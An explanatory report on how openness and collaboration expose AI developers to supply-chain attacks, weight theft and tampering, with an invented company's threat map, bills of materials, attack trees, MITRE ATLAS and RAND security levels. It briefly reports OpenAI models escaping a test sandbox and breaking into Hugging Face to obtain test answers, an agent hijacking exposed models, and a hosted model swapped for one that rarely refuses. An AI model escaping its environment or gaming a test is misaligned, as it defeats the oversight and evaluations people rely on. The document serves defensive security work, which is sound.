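# Security risks that openness and collaboration create for AI developers

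## What AI developers share and what attackers want from them

AI developers seldom build a system alone. They use public code, adapt models and datasets that others have published, and rent computers that other customers also use. They give business partners and outside testers access to parts of the system, and many publish some of it. Sharing saves money and lets outsiders check the work, but it also makes each developer's security depend on people it does not employ and often cannot identify.

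A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker could try to enter it, take something from it or alter it. A trust link is any arrangement that lets one organisation's code, data, staff or keys act inside another's systems. Attackers look for a path, which is a chain of trust links from a point they can reach to something worth stealing or altering. Suppose an AI company's build pipeline (the automated steps that turn source code into released software) holds a password to the company's storage and downloads a small program maintained by a volunteer every night. Anyone who takes over the volunteer's account has a path to the storage. Using that path would be a supply-chain attack, which is an attack that reaches the victim through a supplier or component the victim trusts.

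### Four directions of sharing

Much of what AI developers bring in from outside is software. A dependency is outside software that a developer's own software needs to run, and developers download most dependencies from package registries, which are public services such as PyPI and npm. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) measured 48 open-source projects that AI companies typically use in production. The projects have 4,664 direct dependencies, which have dependencies of their own. The total is 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code, more than any security team will read.

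Developers also download models and datasets from model hubs, which are public sites where people upload and share them. The best known, Hugging Face, holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). A download usually contains several files. *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI* explains that these may include documentation, settings, program code that runs when the model loads, and the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. An engineer can read the code and settings, but inspecting the weights does not reveal how the model will behave, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out.

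Developers also share infrastructure. They use the same hubs, rent space in the same computing clusters, and pay inference providers, which run models on their own machines for other companies. An attack on one company can therefore affect its customers and their customers in turn. In October 2026, criminals attacked a cloud company where the inference provider Fireworks kept its research machines, and used it to reach those machines and customer data. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that this was the second breach at Fireworks in a month. Notion, which makes workplace software, then announced that the breaches had affected some of its customers.

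A developer also gives access to vendors who maintain its systems, partners who resell or host its models, and testers who look for dangerous behaviour. How much access they get varies widely. In an October 2023 post quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft. Other outsiders could query its most capable models without holding a copy.

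Finally, developers release weights and code, publish papers and give conference talks. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its training data and code are public. A developer can remove a package, leave a cloud company or close a tester's account, but it cannot recall a released file that thousands of people have copied.

### What there is to steal, and who steals it

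For a company that does not release the weights of its best models, those weights are usually the most valuable single target. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported cost of 78 million dollars in computing to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and an estimated cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to run it. Someone who steals the weights pays only the running cost and escapes the restrictions and monitoring that the developer applies to paying users. By early 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked and could not be recovered.

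Training methods are valuable as well, and are harder to protect. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival that learns a year's worth of them gains roughly as much as it would from tripling its hardware. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) cite that figure in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's sequel on the subject, and identify 44 ways such knowledge can leak, many of which do not involve hacking. The experts they consulted thought even weak attackers could exploit careless talk, recruitment of staff and sloppy procedure.

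Attackers want some things mainly because they lead to others:

- Credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program into a system. Arghire (2026) described in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* how hackers harvest tokens for AI services and run models at the victim's expense.
- Control of a release channel, through which a developer's users receive software they already trust. In one case in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), a leaked key that nobody had revoked led to stolen tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub, and from there to a malicious release on PyPI that stole still more credentials.
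- User data, including billing records, private datasets and whatever customers type into a model.
- Computing time. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) notes that an inference server without a login lets a stranger use up costly processors, and sometimes copy or corrupt the models on it. In *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, Markovic (2026) reported on attackers who had automated the search: their AI agent takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

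Criminals account for much of this. Investigators attributed the first Fireworks breach to a well-known group that works for money. Money also explains why attackers want tokens and processors, which are easy to use or sell. State attackers are more patient. In Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026), Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said that China and Russia worry him in particular because their operators face no penalty for experimenting on real targets. His colleague Rick Anthony described attackers who publish useful packages and build a good record as volunteers before they add anything harmful. These attackers don't need to break in, because open projects invite contributions from strangers.

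Insiders already have access to some of a developer's secrets. In January 2026 a jury in California convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he had copied more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputing software to a personal account over about a year, while secretly dealing with two technology companies in China. His theft of designs and documents fits RAND's warning that a developer can guard its weights well and still lose the knowledge behind them.

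Since July 2026, the list of attackers has had to include AI agents that no person directed to attack. OpenAI (2026) found that its own models, during a test of hacking skill, had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Nobody had chosen Hugging Face as the target. Benchmark answers would have ranked low on most lists of things to protect, so the case also casts doubt on the usual way of predicting what attackers will target.

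### Secrecy, integrity and service

Security specialists classify harms by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) applies this scheme to AI systems, and *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) includes harm from accidents as well as attacks.

Secrecy is lost when someone obtains material they should not have, and stopping the intrusion does not recover the copies. In September 2026 a seller offered code from the French developer Mistral. The company denied a new breach, and Amir (2026) observed in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the code looked much like material that had leaked in May. If it was the same material, Mistral was still dealing with the May leak four months later.

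Integrity fails when someone alters an asset but leaves it in place. Prime Intellect, an AI infrastructure company, disclosed in November 2026 that an intruder had replaced a DeepSeek model it hosted with a modified copy that almost never refused harmful requests. Faisal (2026) reported in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* that the copy scored the same as the original on two tests of ability. A customer who checked only the quality of its answers would not have noticed the replacement.

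Loss of service means a system is unavailable when somebody needs it. An attacker can cause this by flooding or wrecking the system, and a supplier can cause it unintentionally. While investigating the July intrusion, Hugging Face's staff sent records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The staff finished the work on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

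### How sharing adds exposure

Sharing gives attackers more ways in. If a developer has *n* trust links, each with the same independent chance *p* of letting an attacker through in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one per cent, that chance is about 10 per cent for ten links, 39 per cent for fifty and 63 per cent for a hundred. A developer with many links can therefore choose every supplier carefully and still expect a failure somewhere. These assumptions simplify real links. Some don't give attackers access to anything valuable, and many fail together, because thousands of companies install the same popular package and one compromise reaches all of them on the same day.

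It also multiplies copies. A thief needs only one copy of a model or a dataset, so the holder with the poorest security sets the level for everyone. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the centre of their advice on training methods: fewer places where the secret exists, and fewer people who know all of it. The logic runs out once the developer publishes. RAND remarks that after a model's public release there is no longer any point in securing particular copies of it. (There is still every reason to protect them against tampering, as the Prime Intellect case shows.)

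Attackers can also learn from what developers share. Public code shows which packages a developer uses, and papers and talks describe how its systems fit together. Attackers can practise on public models too. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) describes the technique: an attacker who cannot see inside a model builds a substitute, searches it for inputs that produce errors, and tries those inputs on the real target. The inputs often work because different models tend to make the same mistakes. If a model related to the target is openly available, the attacker can use it instead of building a substitute.

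But if an attacker can practise on a substitute, as that last finding suggests, hiding the design protected less than its owner supposed.

### The case that openness protects

Defenders of openness draw on a long tradition. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used." *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this idea and grants that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder. But it argues against relying on secrecy, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and a designer who trusts in secrecy has less reason to look for flaws.

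The practical benefit of openness is that outsiders can inspect the work. When the American standards agency NIST chooses a new cipher, it requires full public descriptions of the candidates and invites everyone to attack them, and companies that keep the rest of their systems secret use the winners. But Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix faults promptly. A typical collection has 11,508 packages, and many of them surely get little study and few prompt fixes.

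Openness also makes a developer less dependent on any one supplier. By August 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that a few closed models create single points of failure, and that outsiders cannot detect some of the ways they fail. The signatories have commercial interests in the matter, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not join them. But Hugging Face's experience in July supports the point about dependence, since its investigators needed a model that no provider could withhold.

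This reasoning does not apply to everything a developer owns. Kerckhoffs's principle separates the method, which the enemy may know, from the key, which must stay secret. Credentials are keys in this sense, and unreleased weights are what the method protects. If its safeguards are sound, a developer loses little by publishing how they work, but publishing the weights gives away what the safeguards protect. Stolen weights are also harder to deal with than a stolen key, because the owner can cancel the key within minutes, while a stolen model keeps working for whoever has it.

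Kerckhoffs's principle requires only that a cipher stay secure when attackers know its design. People sometimes stretch it to cover the tools used to break ciphers. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on using AI to test ciphers, starts from the principle and concludes that the AI doing the testing should be open public infrastructure. There may be good reasons for that, but it doesn't follow from the principle.

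Method and secret are also harder to separate in AI than in cryptography. Hall and colleagues observe that a model's training data shapes how it works, so releasing the weights can unintentionally expose private data. Inspection is weaker too, because outsiders can experiment with the weights but cannot read them as they would read code. Repair is harder still. Even the signatories of the open letter accept that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

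Training methods are part of a system's design, so safeguards shouldn't depend on rivals not knowing them. Their commercial value does depend on that, however, and Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't address commercial value. A developer can reasonably keep its training methods secret, provided that it builds its defences as if attackers had already read them.

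## Mapping what is shared and who can reach it

Before a developer can protect anything, its staff need a written record of what they have that is worth stealing or altering, and of every way an outsider could reach it. Making this record takes four steps.

1. List the assets. The weights, the customers' data and the release key (the credential that lets its holder publish software in the developer's name) are obvious entries. Minor things belong there too, such as the test answers behind the July break-in at Hugging Face.
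2. List every trust link. No one person knows them all. Invoices show the vendors, build files show the packages, and each cloud's administration page shows the live keys.
3. Record what each link carries, which may be code that will run, a credential, data or a copy of an asset. *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI* suggests useful questions for this step: who produced the exact version in use, which program will interpret it, and which files, secrets and networks it will be able to reach.
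4. Follow the chains. Start at each point that outsiders control and trace the links inward, then start at each asset and trace them back out. Working backwards often turns up people and programs that nobody had thought of as having access.

### An invented developer

Tarn, an invented company with forty staff, trains a language model, keeps the weights private and sells access to the model. It also publishes a small client program on PyPI, which customers install to reach the model.

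Tarn rents two clouds, called North and South here. It trains its models in North and stores the weights and the release key there. Its build pipeline runs in South but needs to fetch things from North, so it holds a credential that the staff call the deploy key. The deploy key gives access to both the weights and the release key, because the engineer who set it up found one credential simpler than two.

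| Outside party | What the link carries | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of 412 packages | Code, which the pipeline downloads every night | Inside the build pipeline |
| Data vendor | Labelled conversations, and a script that converts them to Tarn's format | The pipeline runs the script on each delivery |
| Inference provider | A copy of the weights at every release | The provider's own machines |
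| Outside tester | An account for querying unreleased models | Tarn's test server |
| The two cloud companies | Everything Tarn stores and runs | North and South |

Following the chains gives at least three paths to the weights or the release key:

- **Package path:** a volunteer's account → an altered package → the build pipeline → the deploy key → the release key. The attacker can now send a harmful client program to every customer.
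- **Vendor path:** the vendor's computer → an altered conversion script → the build pipeline → the deploy key → the weights.
- **Provider path:** an intruder on the provider's machines → the provider's copy of the weights.

The deploy key lies on two of the three paths. Ranking suppliers by importance would not have revealed it, because the key isn't a supplier. It connects two systems that Tarn thinks of as its own. Tarn can cut both paths without giving up any package or vendor, but it needs to use separate keys for separate jobs and keep the keys to the weights and the release key away from any job that runs outsiders' code. The third path, through the provider, doesn't depend on the deploy key and would stay open.

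### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. It would fill in the first row of Tarn's table. In July 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from thirteen other countries set out what an SBOM should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has seventeen fields. Nine describe the document itself, such as who wrote it, with which tool and at what stage of the build. The rest describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence and dependencies, plus a hash and the hashing method. (A hash is a short string computed from a file. If anyone changes the file, the string no longer matches.)

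An SBOM is most useful when someone announces a flaw in a package, because Tarn's staff can search the list instead of asking every engineer. CISA wants lists complete enough that a company can conclude it is unaffected if the package isn't there. Under the previous guidance, from 2021, lists needed to include only top-level dependencies, so a missing package didn't show that the company was unaffected. Under the new guidance, lists should also include the dependencies of those dependencies.

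But none of an SBOM's seventeen fields records what access a component has when it runs, which is what matters most on Tarn's map. The list would show that Tarn uses a text-formatting package, but not that the package runs next to the deploy key. Searching the list also helps only with flaws that somebody has reported, and according to *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, disclosure through public vulnerability databases can take up to 392 days. A signature on an SBOM proves who wrote the list and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the list is correct.

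Models and datasets need further fields, and several groups have proposed an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, to hold them. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a list of about fifty such fields in seven categories. They include a model's producer, hash and lineage (the earlier models it came from), the origin and labelling of each dataset, and the flow of data between the system's parts and outside services. Tarn's inference provider would appear in the data-flow entries, and its data vendor in the dataset entries.

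The G7 elements are voluntary. In *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), Allan Friedman and Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, object that a voluntary list cannot serve as a minimum. They add that entries such as "security controls" are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They propose a shorter core list that most suppliers could provide today, and they would expect every AIBOM to include or accompany a full SBOM, since AI systems are software.

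The AIBOMs that people can generate today are incomplete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran an open-source generator on 97,940 models, each with more than a hundred downloads, from a collection of nearly three million. The generator reads a model's public page and files, fills in a standard form and scores it out of 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7. These scores overstate how complete the forms are, because 20 of the 100 points are for fields that every valid form contains. The average for model documentation, which includes training data and known limitations, was 19.5 per cent.

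| Information | Share of the 97,940 forms that had it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to a version-controlled code repository | 59% |
| Any dataset | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Research paper | 14% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with more than placeholder text | 0.2% |

The dataset figure is probably the most serious for defenders. If researchers discovered that someone had poisoned a popular dataset, defenders could not tell from these forms whether the 61 per cent of models that name no dataset were trained on it.

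The generator is partly responsible for the missing information. Seven documentation fields, including intended use, were empty in every form, and it is hard to believe that none of the publishers had described what their models were for. Erfan and colleagues accept that the tool's extraction rules may have affected the results. The study therefore measures what a developer gets from today's tools, which is less than what publishers have disclosed.

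Better tools won't recover information that companies withhold. Friedman and Leiserson point out that the makers of many of the largest commercial models treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the gaps are worst for the models that most people use. They want suppliers to record such gaps openly, and CISA asks authors to state whether they don't know a fact or are withholding it. Tarn should do the same on its map, because a blank space looks like the absence of a link. An entry such as "vendor will not tell us who labels the data" gives Tarn something to raise before the contract comes up for renewal.

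### Diagrams, checklists and trees

A data-flow diagram shows how information moves between the parts of a system. Analysts draw outside parties, programs and data stores as different shapes and join them with arrows. They then add dashed lines, called trust boundaries, wherever control passes from one party to another. Every arrow that crosses a trust boundary is worth examining. On Tarn's diagram, these arrows run from PyPI and the data vendor into the pipeline, and from the pipeline to the inference provider.

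The diagram can hide risks if its labels are incomplete. If an engineer labels the vendor's arrow only "training data", the diagram won't show the conversion script that comes with the data, and readers will miss the vendor path. Credentials are also easy to leave out, because a key that stays in the pipeline all year doesn't look like a flow.

STRIDE is a checklist for going over such a diagram. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote it at Microsoft in 1999, and the name comes from the initials of six threats. For Tarn they raise questions like these:

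- Spoofing, or pretending to be someone else: can anyone except the vendor upload files to the vendor's folder?
- Tampering: would Tarn notice if a delivery had changed on the way?
- Repudiation, or denying an action afterwards: every job in the pipeline uses the same deploy key, so how would Tarn prove which one had read the weights?
- Information disclosure: does the inference provider delete old copies of the weights?
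- Denial of service: can Tarn serve its customers if that provider goes down?
- Elevation of privilege, or gaining more access than intended: why does a text-formatting package get everything the pipeline can reach?

The checklist prompts people to ask dull but useful questions, such as the one about repudiation, which Tarn's staff would probably never have asked otherwise. Its weakness is that it covers one part of the diagram at a time. Thirty parts and six threats make 180 questions, and the checklist doesn't show when the answers to three of them combine into an attack path.

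Attack trees deal with combinations. Bruce Schneier popularised them in 1999. The analyst writes an attacker's goal at the top, puts the ways of achieving it underneath, and breaks each of those down again. Some branches are alternatives, and others list things that the attacker needs all at once. Part of Tarn's tree looks like this:

- Copy Tarn's weights, by **any** of:
  - taking them from North's storage, which requires **both**:
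    - the deploy key
    - a connection from a network address that the storage accepts
  - taking the inference provider's copy
  - bribing an employee who has access

A defender has to block every alternative route, but if a route requires two things, denying the attacker either one is enough to block it. Tarn's storage accepts connections from anywhere, so a thief currently needs only the deploy key. If Tarn restricted access to the pipeline's own address, a stolen copy of the key would be useless elsewhere. A malicious package would still get through, because it runs inside the pipeline and connects from the allowed address.

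The analyst chooses the goal at the top of each attack tree, so an asset that nobody thought worth stealing gets no tree.

### A catalogue of known attacks

Diagrams, checklists and trees all depend on what the people using them can think of. A catalogue of attacks that others have carried out or demonstrated helps them think of more. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains one for AI systems called ATLAS. The July 2026 edition of MITRE ATLAS (2026) lists sixteen tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims, such as getting in, stealing passwords or taking data out. Each tactic includes techniques, which are methods of achieving it.

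Each technique has a maturity rating. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). "Demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. For example, collecting public models and datasets to prepare an attack is rated Realized, while searching journals and conference papers for a victim's methods is rated Feasible. A small company can use the ratings to decide what to check first, though a low rating may mean that nobody has caught an attacker using the technique yet.

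Tarn's staff can take each path on their map and look for matching entries. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, reproduces several of these entries. *AI Supply Chain Compromise* is the general one and covers hardware, data, software and models. *Data* is more specific and describes attackers who poison a private dataset by changing the labels at an outside labelling service. Tarn's map omits this risk, since it treats the vendor as dangerous only because of its script. Fixing the deploy key would not stop poisoned labels, which reach the weights through training.

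ATLAS also describes what attackers do once inside a system. Its entry on lateral movement, which MITRE added in October 2025, lists places they may go next, including model registries, notebooks and training pipelines. The security company Trend Micro contributed a case study in which a supply-chain compromise in a cloud system could let attackers poison a model's development pipeline.

The catalogue is growing fast. In September 2025 it held 112 techniques and sub-techniques and 33 case studies. EC-Council, a training company, later counted 170 techniques and 57 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes new editions monthly. The growth reflects both new attacks and more people writing them up. A map that Tarn checked against the 2025 edition therefore needs checking again. Even a larger catalogue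 won't include facts specific to Tarn, such as that its deploy key works in two places.

### How maps go wrong

If Tarn's staff checked their map a month later against what the company actually runs, they would probably find several kinds of mistakes.

**Indirect dependencies.** Tarn's engineers chose 38 of the 412 packages. The others were dependencies of those 38, and an inventory based on the engineers' memories would have missed them. Even a scan of all 412 can miss code that someone pasted in from another project. CISA recommends listing pasted code as if it were the company's own copy of that project, so that later warnings about the original can be matched to it.

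**Suppliers' suppliers.** The inference provider rents its machines from a cloud company that has no contract with Tarn, much as Fireworks did. The data vendor passes the labelling on to another firm. Tarn's table omits both companies, although each belongs on a path to the weights. Friedman and Leiserson propose recording the supplier of a dataset or model separately from its creator. Tarn can ask its vendors to name these companies and to notify it when they change.

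**Forgotten keys.** A contractor who left in the spring still has a working key to North because nobody revoked it, the same lapse as in the LiteLLM case. Staff can't report keys they have forgotten, but the clouds can list every live key and when someone last used it. Tarn should revoke any that nobody claims.

**Secrets inside logs.** An engineer let the outside tester read the pipeline's logs to find out why a test kept failing. One error message in the logs prints a whole command, including the deploy key. That creates a fourth path: the tester's laptop → the logs → the deploy key → the weights. No diagram showed this path because everyone thought of the logs as text for debugging. Three of the four paths now go through the deploy key. The records that AI coding tools such as Cursor keep of their agents' work can also contain secrets.

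**Tools that nobody approved.** An engineer connected an AI coding assistant to Tarn's code to fix a bug. The assistant installed two packages and connected to an outside service, and the engineer accepted the changes without telling anyone. According to MITRE ATLAS, agents are attractive targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. They are also hard to list because some exist only for one task, so an inventory on Monday may miss agents that ran on Sunday. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding a system's autonomy to its elements but left it out, partly because countries may deal with it through other rules. Tarn will do better to map the limits on what any agent an engineer starts may install, read and contact than to list the agents themselves.

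### How often to redo the map

Parts of the map go out of date at different speeds. Packages change fastest, and CISA asks for a new SBOM with every build or release. That is reasonable only if the build pipeline generates the SBOM automatically. For cloud software that changes many times a day, CISA says that sending customers every new SBOM could overwhelm both them and the supplier, and suggests letting customers fetch snapshots automatically.

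Reviewing a component only when it is first adopted isn't enough. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes attackers who publish a sound component, wait for people to adopt it and then release a malicious update. The update can go unnoticed because developers tend to examine a component most closely when they first choose it. Models carry the same risk if a developer downloads whichever version the publisher currently labels as main, so the map should record the exact revision and its hash.

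Keys and accounts change more slowly than packages. Automatically comparing the cloud providers' lists with the map each day takes little effort and would have caught the contractor's key. The hand-drawn parts need reviewing whenever Tarn signs or drops a supplier, gives anyone new access (the tester's logs, for instance) or has an incident.

Some small changes don't trigger any of these reviews, so someone should retrace all the paths from time to time. For a company of Tarn's size, once a quarter seems about right. By then there will be about three new editions of ATLAS to check against, and the engineers will have forgotten some of the exceptions they made. Between those reviews, a quick test is to pick a live key at random and ask its owner what it opens. If the answer doesn't match the cloud's records, the full review should happen before the end of the quarter.

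## Rating how well each path is protected

A finished map shows the paths but not which one to close first. Deciding that requires judging how capable an attacker would need to be to get through each path, and how likely it is that one will get through this year. Capability can be rated on a reasonably good common scale. There is also a correct formula for likelihood, but very little reliable data to put into it.

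### The RAND scale

The scale comes from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. Sella Nevo and five co-authors wanted companies and officials to mean the same thing when they called a developer secure. The team interviewed 32 people: six national-security officials, six security specialists from industry, fourteen senior staff at leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

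"Securing AI Model Weights" sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, from hobbyists to the handful of best-equipped states. It then lists 38 attack vectors, which are methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories. The list includes a vector if the research found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that nobody had made public.

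| Category | Vectors | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw that the victim hasn't patched |
| Misusing credentials | 4 | Using a key that somebody left exposed |
| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | A backdoor in a login product |
| Going round the main defences | 3 | Taking a second, less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Tampering with a machine-learning component that the victim uses |
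| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a vendor that holds sensitive information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Getting a spy hired |

Only three vectors are labelled "supply chain", but sharing also adds risk in several other categories. For example, giving a partner the weights creates a second copy to protect, and giving a partner a key creates another key that somebody could expose.

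Next, the experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker. Each score is for one operation against an average technology company with ordinary defences. The operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. The published scores are rough averages of the experts' opinions, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors.

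Finally, the authors defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker, and assigned protective measures to them. A measure generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it blocks. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for the strongest, so a company worried only about criminals doesn't need to defend against those eight.

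| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it requires of suppliers | How the developer tests itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Staff check a program's reputation before using it | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | The developer reviews its suppliers' security | Outside reviews, and rewards for people who report flaws |
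| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | A software inventory, and suppliers about as secure as the developer | A first-rate outside team with access to designs and code |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Only approved programs run, and all software meets a strict standard for how it was built | Testers who know how intelligence agencies work, and repeated attempts to get the weights out |
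| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source | A continuing search for flaws that nobody else has found |

Each level includes the measures below it. SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

The supplier column matters most when rating a shared system, because a developer can't reach SL3 by itself. If an inference provider with SL1 security holds a copy of the weights, they are protected only to SL1.

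RAND treats different kinds of attack as independent routes to the weights, so better patching doesn't make up for an employee who would take a bribe. The same reasoning applies to every asset on the map. Each path to an asset is rated by its hardest unavoidable step, and the asset gets the lowest of those ratings.

The scale covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It excludes tampering, poisoned training data and outages, so a developer at SL4 could still serve its customers a tampered-with model like the one at Prime Intellect. For a path that leads to a release key, it makes sense to use RAND's classes of attacker to judge who could alter a release, and to ignore its lists of security measures where they don't fit.

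The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that SL3's measures would stop everybody to thinking that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted that weights can't be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this limit unnecessary or unworkable.

### The levels in use

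RAND offered the levels as a reference, not a compliance regime, but companies still had a use for them. Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies in 2023 that tied security to how dangerous a model was. Such policies often named the attackers to stop but did not yet set out the measures to stop them.

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed a parallel scale of five "insight security levels" for training methods. The scale lists the measures needed to stop each class of attacker, but they deliberately left developers to choose which class to defend against.

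Outsiders can place the leading developers only roughly. RAND's 2026 report describes the lower levels as close to practices that most of them "might already be implementing", but this is a judgement about what is normal in the industry and isn't based on inspections. The 2024 report called SL5, the top level, impossible at the time, partly because developers would first have to invent some of the equipment. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said the SL5 Task Force aimed to make SL5 an option for American labs within three years, by 2028. The group now has more than fifty participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A developer that claimed SL5 today would need very strong evidence. A well-run developer seems more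 likely to be at SL2 with parts of SL3, though this is only a guess.

When a developer does state a level, readers also need to know where it applies. RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public service, and machines that another organisation runs. A developer that says it meets SL3 might do so on its training cluster but not on a partner's servers.

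Governments could require developers to meet a security level, but the scale alone would not be enough. In a separate study of how regulators enforce security standards in nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND identified four elements that a working regime needs: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The security levels provide at most a draft of the requirements. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the top level and argues that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers who have few resources.

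### Adding up the chances

A security level describes who should fail to get through. It doesn't give the chance that somebody succeeds this year. The earlier formula for trust links gave every link the same chance of failing. If each path *i* has its own yearly chance *p*ᵢ, and the paths still fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ)

where ∏ means "multiply these together". The figures that follow are illustrations, not measurements.

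If forty links each have an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 33 per cent. With twenty links it is about 18 per cent, so halving the number of links removes a little less than half the risk.

Links are seldom equally risky, and one bad link can matter more than all the rest. If thirty-nine links each have a 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised and one has a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 23 per cent. Making the thirty-nine perfectly secure would reduce that only to 20 per cent, while reducing the bad link's risk to 0.1 per cent would reduce it to about 4 per cent. A developer that spreads its security budget evenly over its suppliers is therefore probably wasting most of it.

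Now suppose that all forty links depend on one provider, which has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, and that they fail only when it does. The expected number of failed links is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, the same as for forty independent links that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing. The chance of any failure drops from 33 per cent to 1 per cent. But when the provider fails, all forty links fail together, which would almost never happen with independent links.

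Whether the single provider is the better choice depends on how much damage a failure would do. A company that could survive losing one supplier but not forty may reasonably prefer more frequent, smaller failures. Either way, the provider needs its own entry on the map, listing the loss of all forty links. If the developer rates the links one at a time, each looks like a modest risk, and the developer misses the combined loss.

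Within a single path, RAND counts only independent layers of defence, because one shared weakness can let an attacker through several layers at once. If two independent layers each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of getting through both. If the same administrator's password opens both layers, that chance rises to 10 per cent.

### Why the probabilities are guesses

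Few developers have enough links or enough years of records to estimate *p* from their own experience. If each of forty links has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance of a year without failures is about 67 per cent. If the true figure is 3 per cent, that chance is still about 30 per cent. A developer therefore can't tell from one year without failures whether its links are three times as dangerous as it hoped.

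Unlike storms or disk failures, attackers also choose where to strike. When a developer closes one path, some attackers move to another, which raises the chance of failure there.

RAND's scores are for a single operation, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, ten attempts a year give about a 1 per cent chance of at least one success, and a hundred give nearly 10 per cent. Anything that makes attempts cheaper therefore raises *p*, even if no attacker becomes more skilful.

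Estimating security by the price of breaking it, as some people do, overstates the protection against the attackers who are hardest to stop. RAND gives the example of a claim that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way of taking over the Chrome browser. A state that already has one can use it again for very little.

### Penetration tests and red teams

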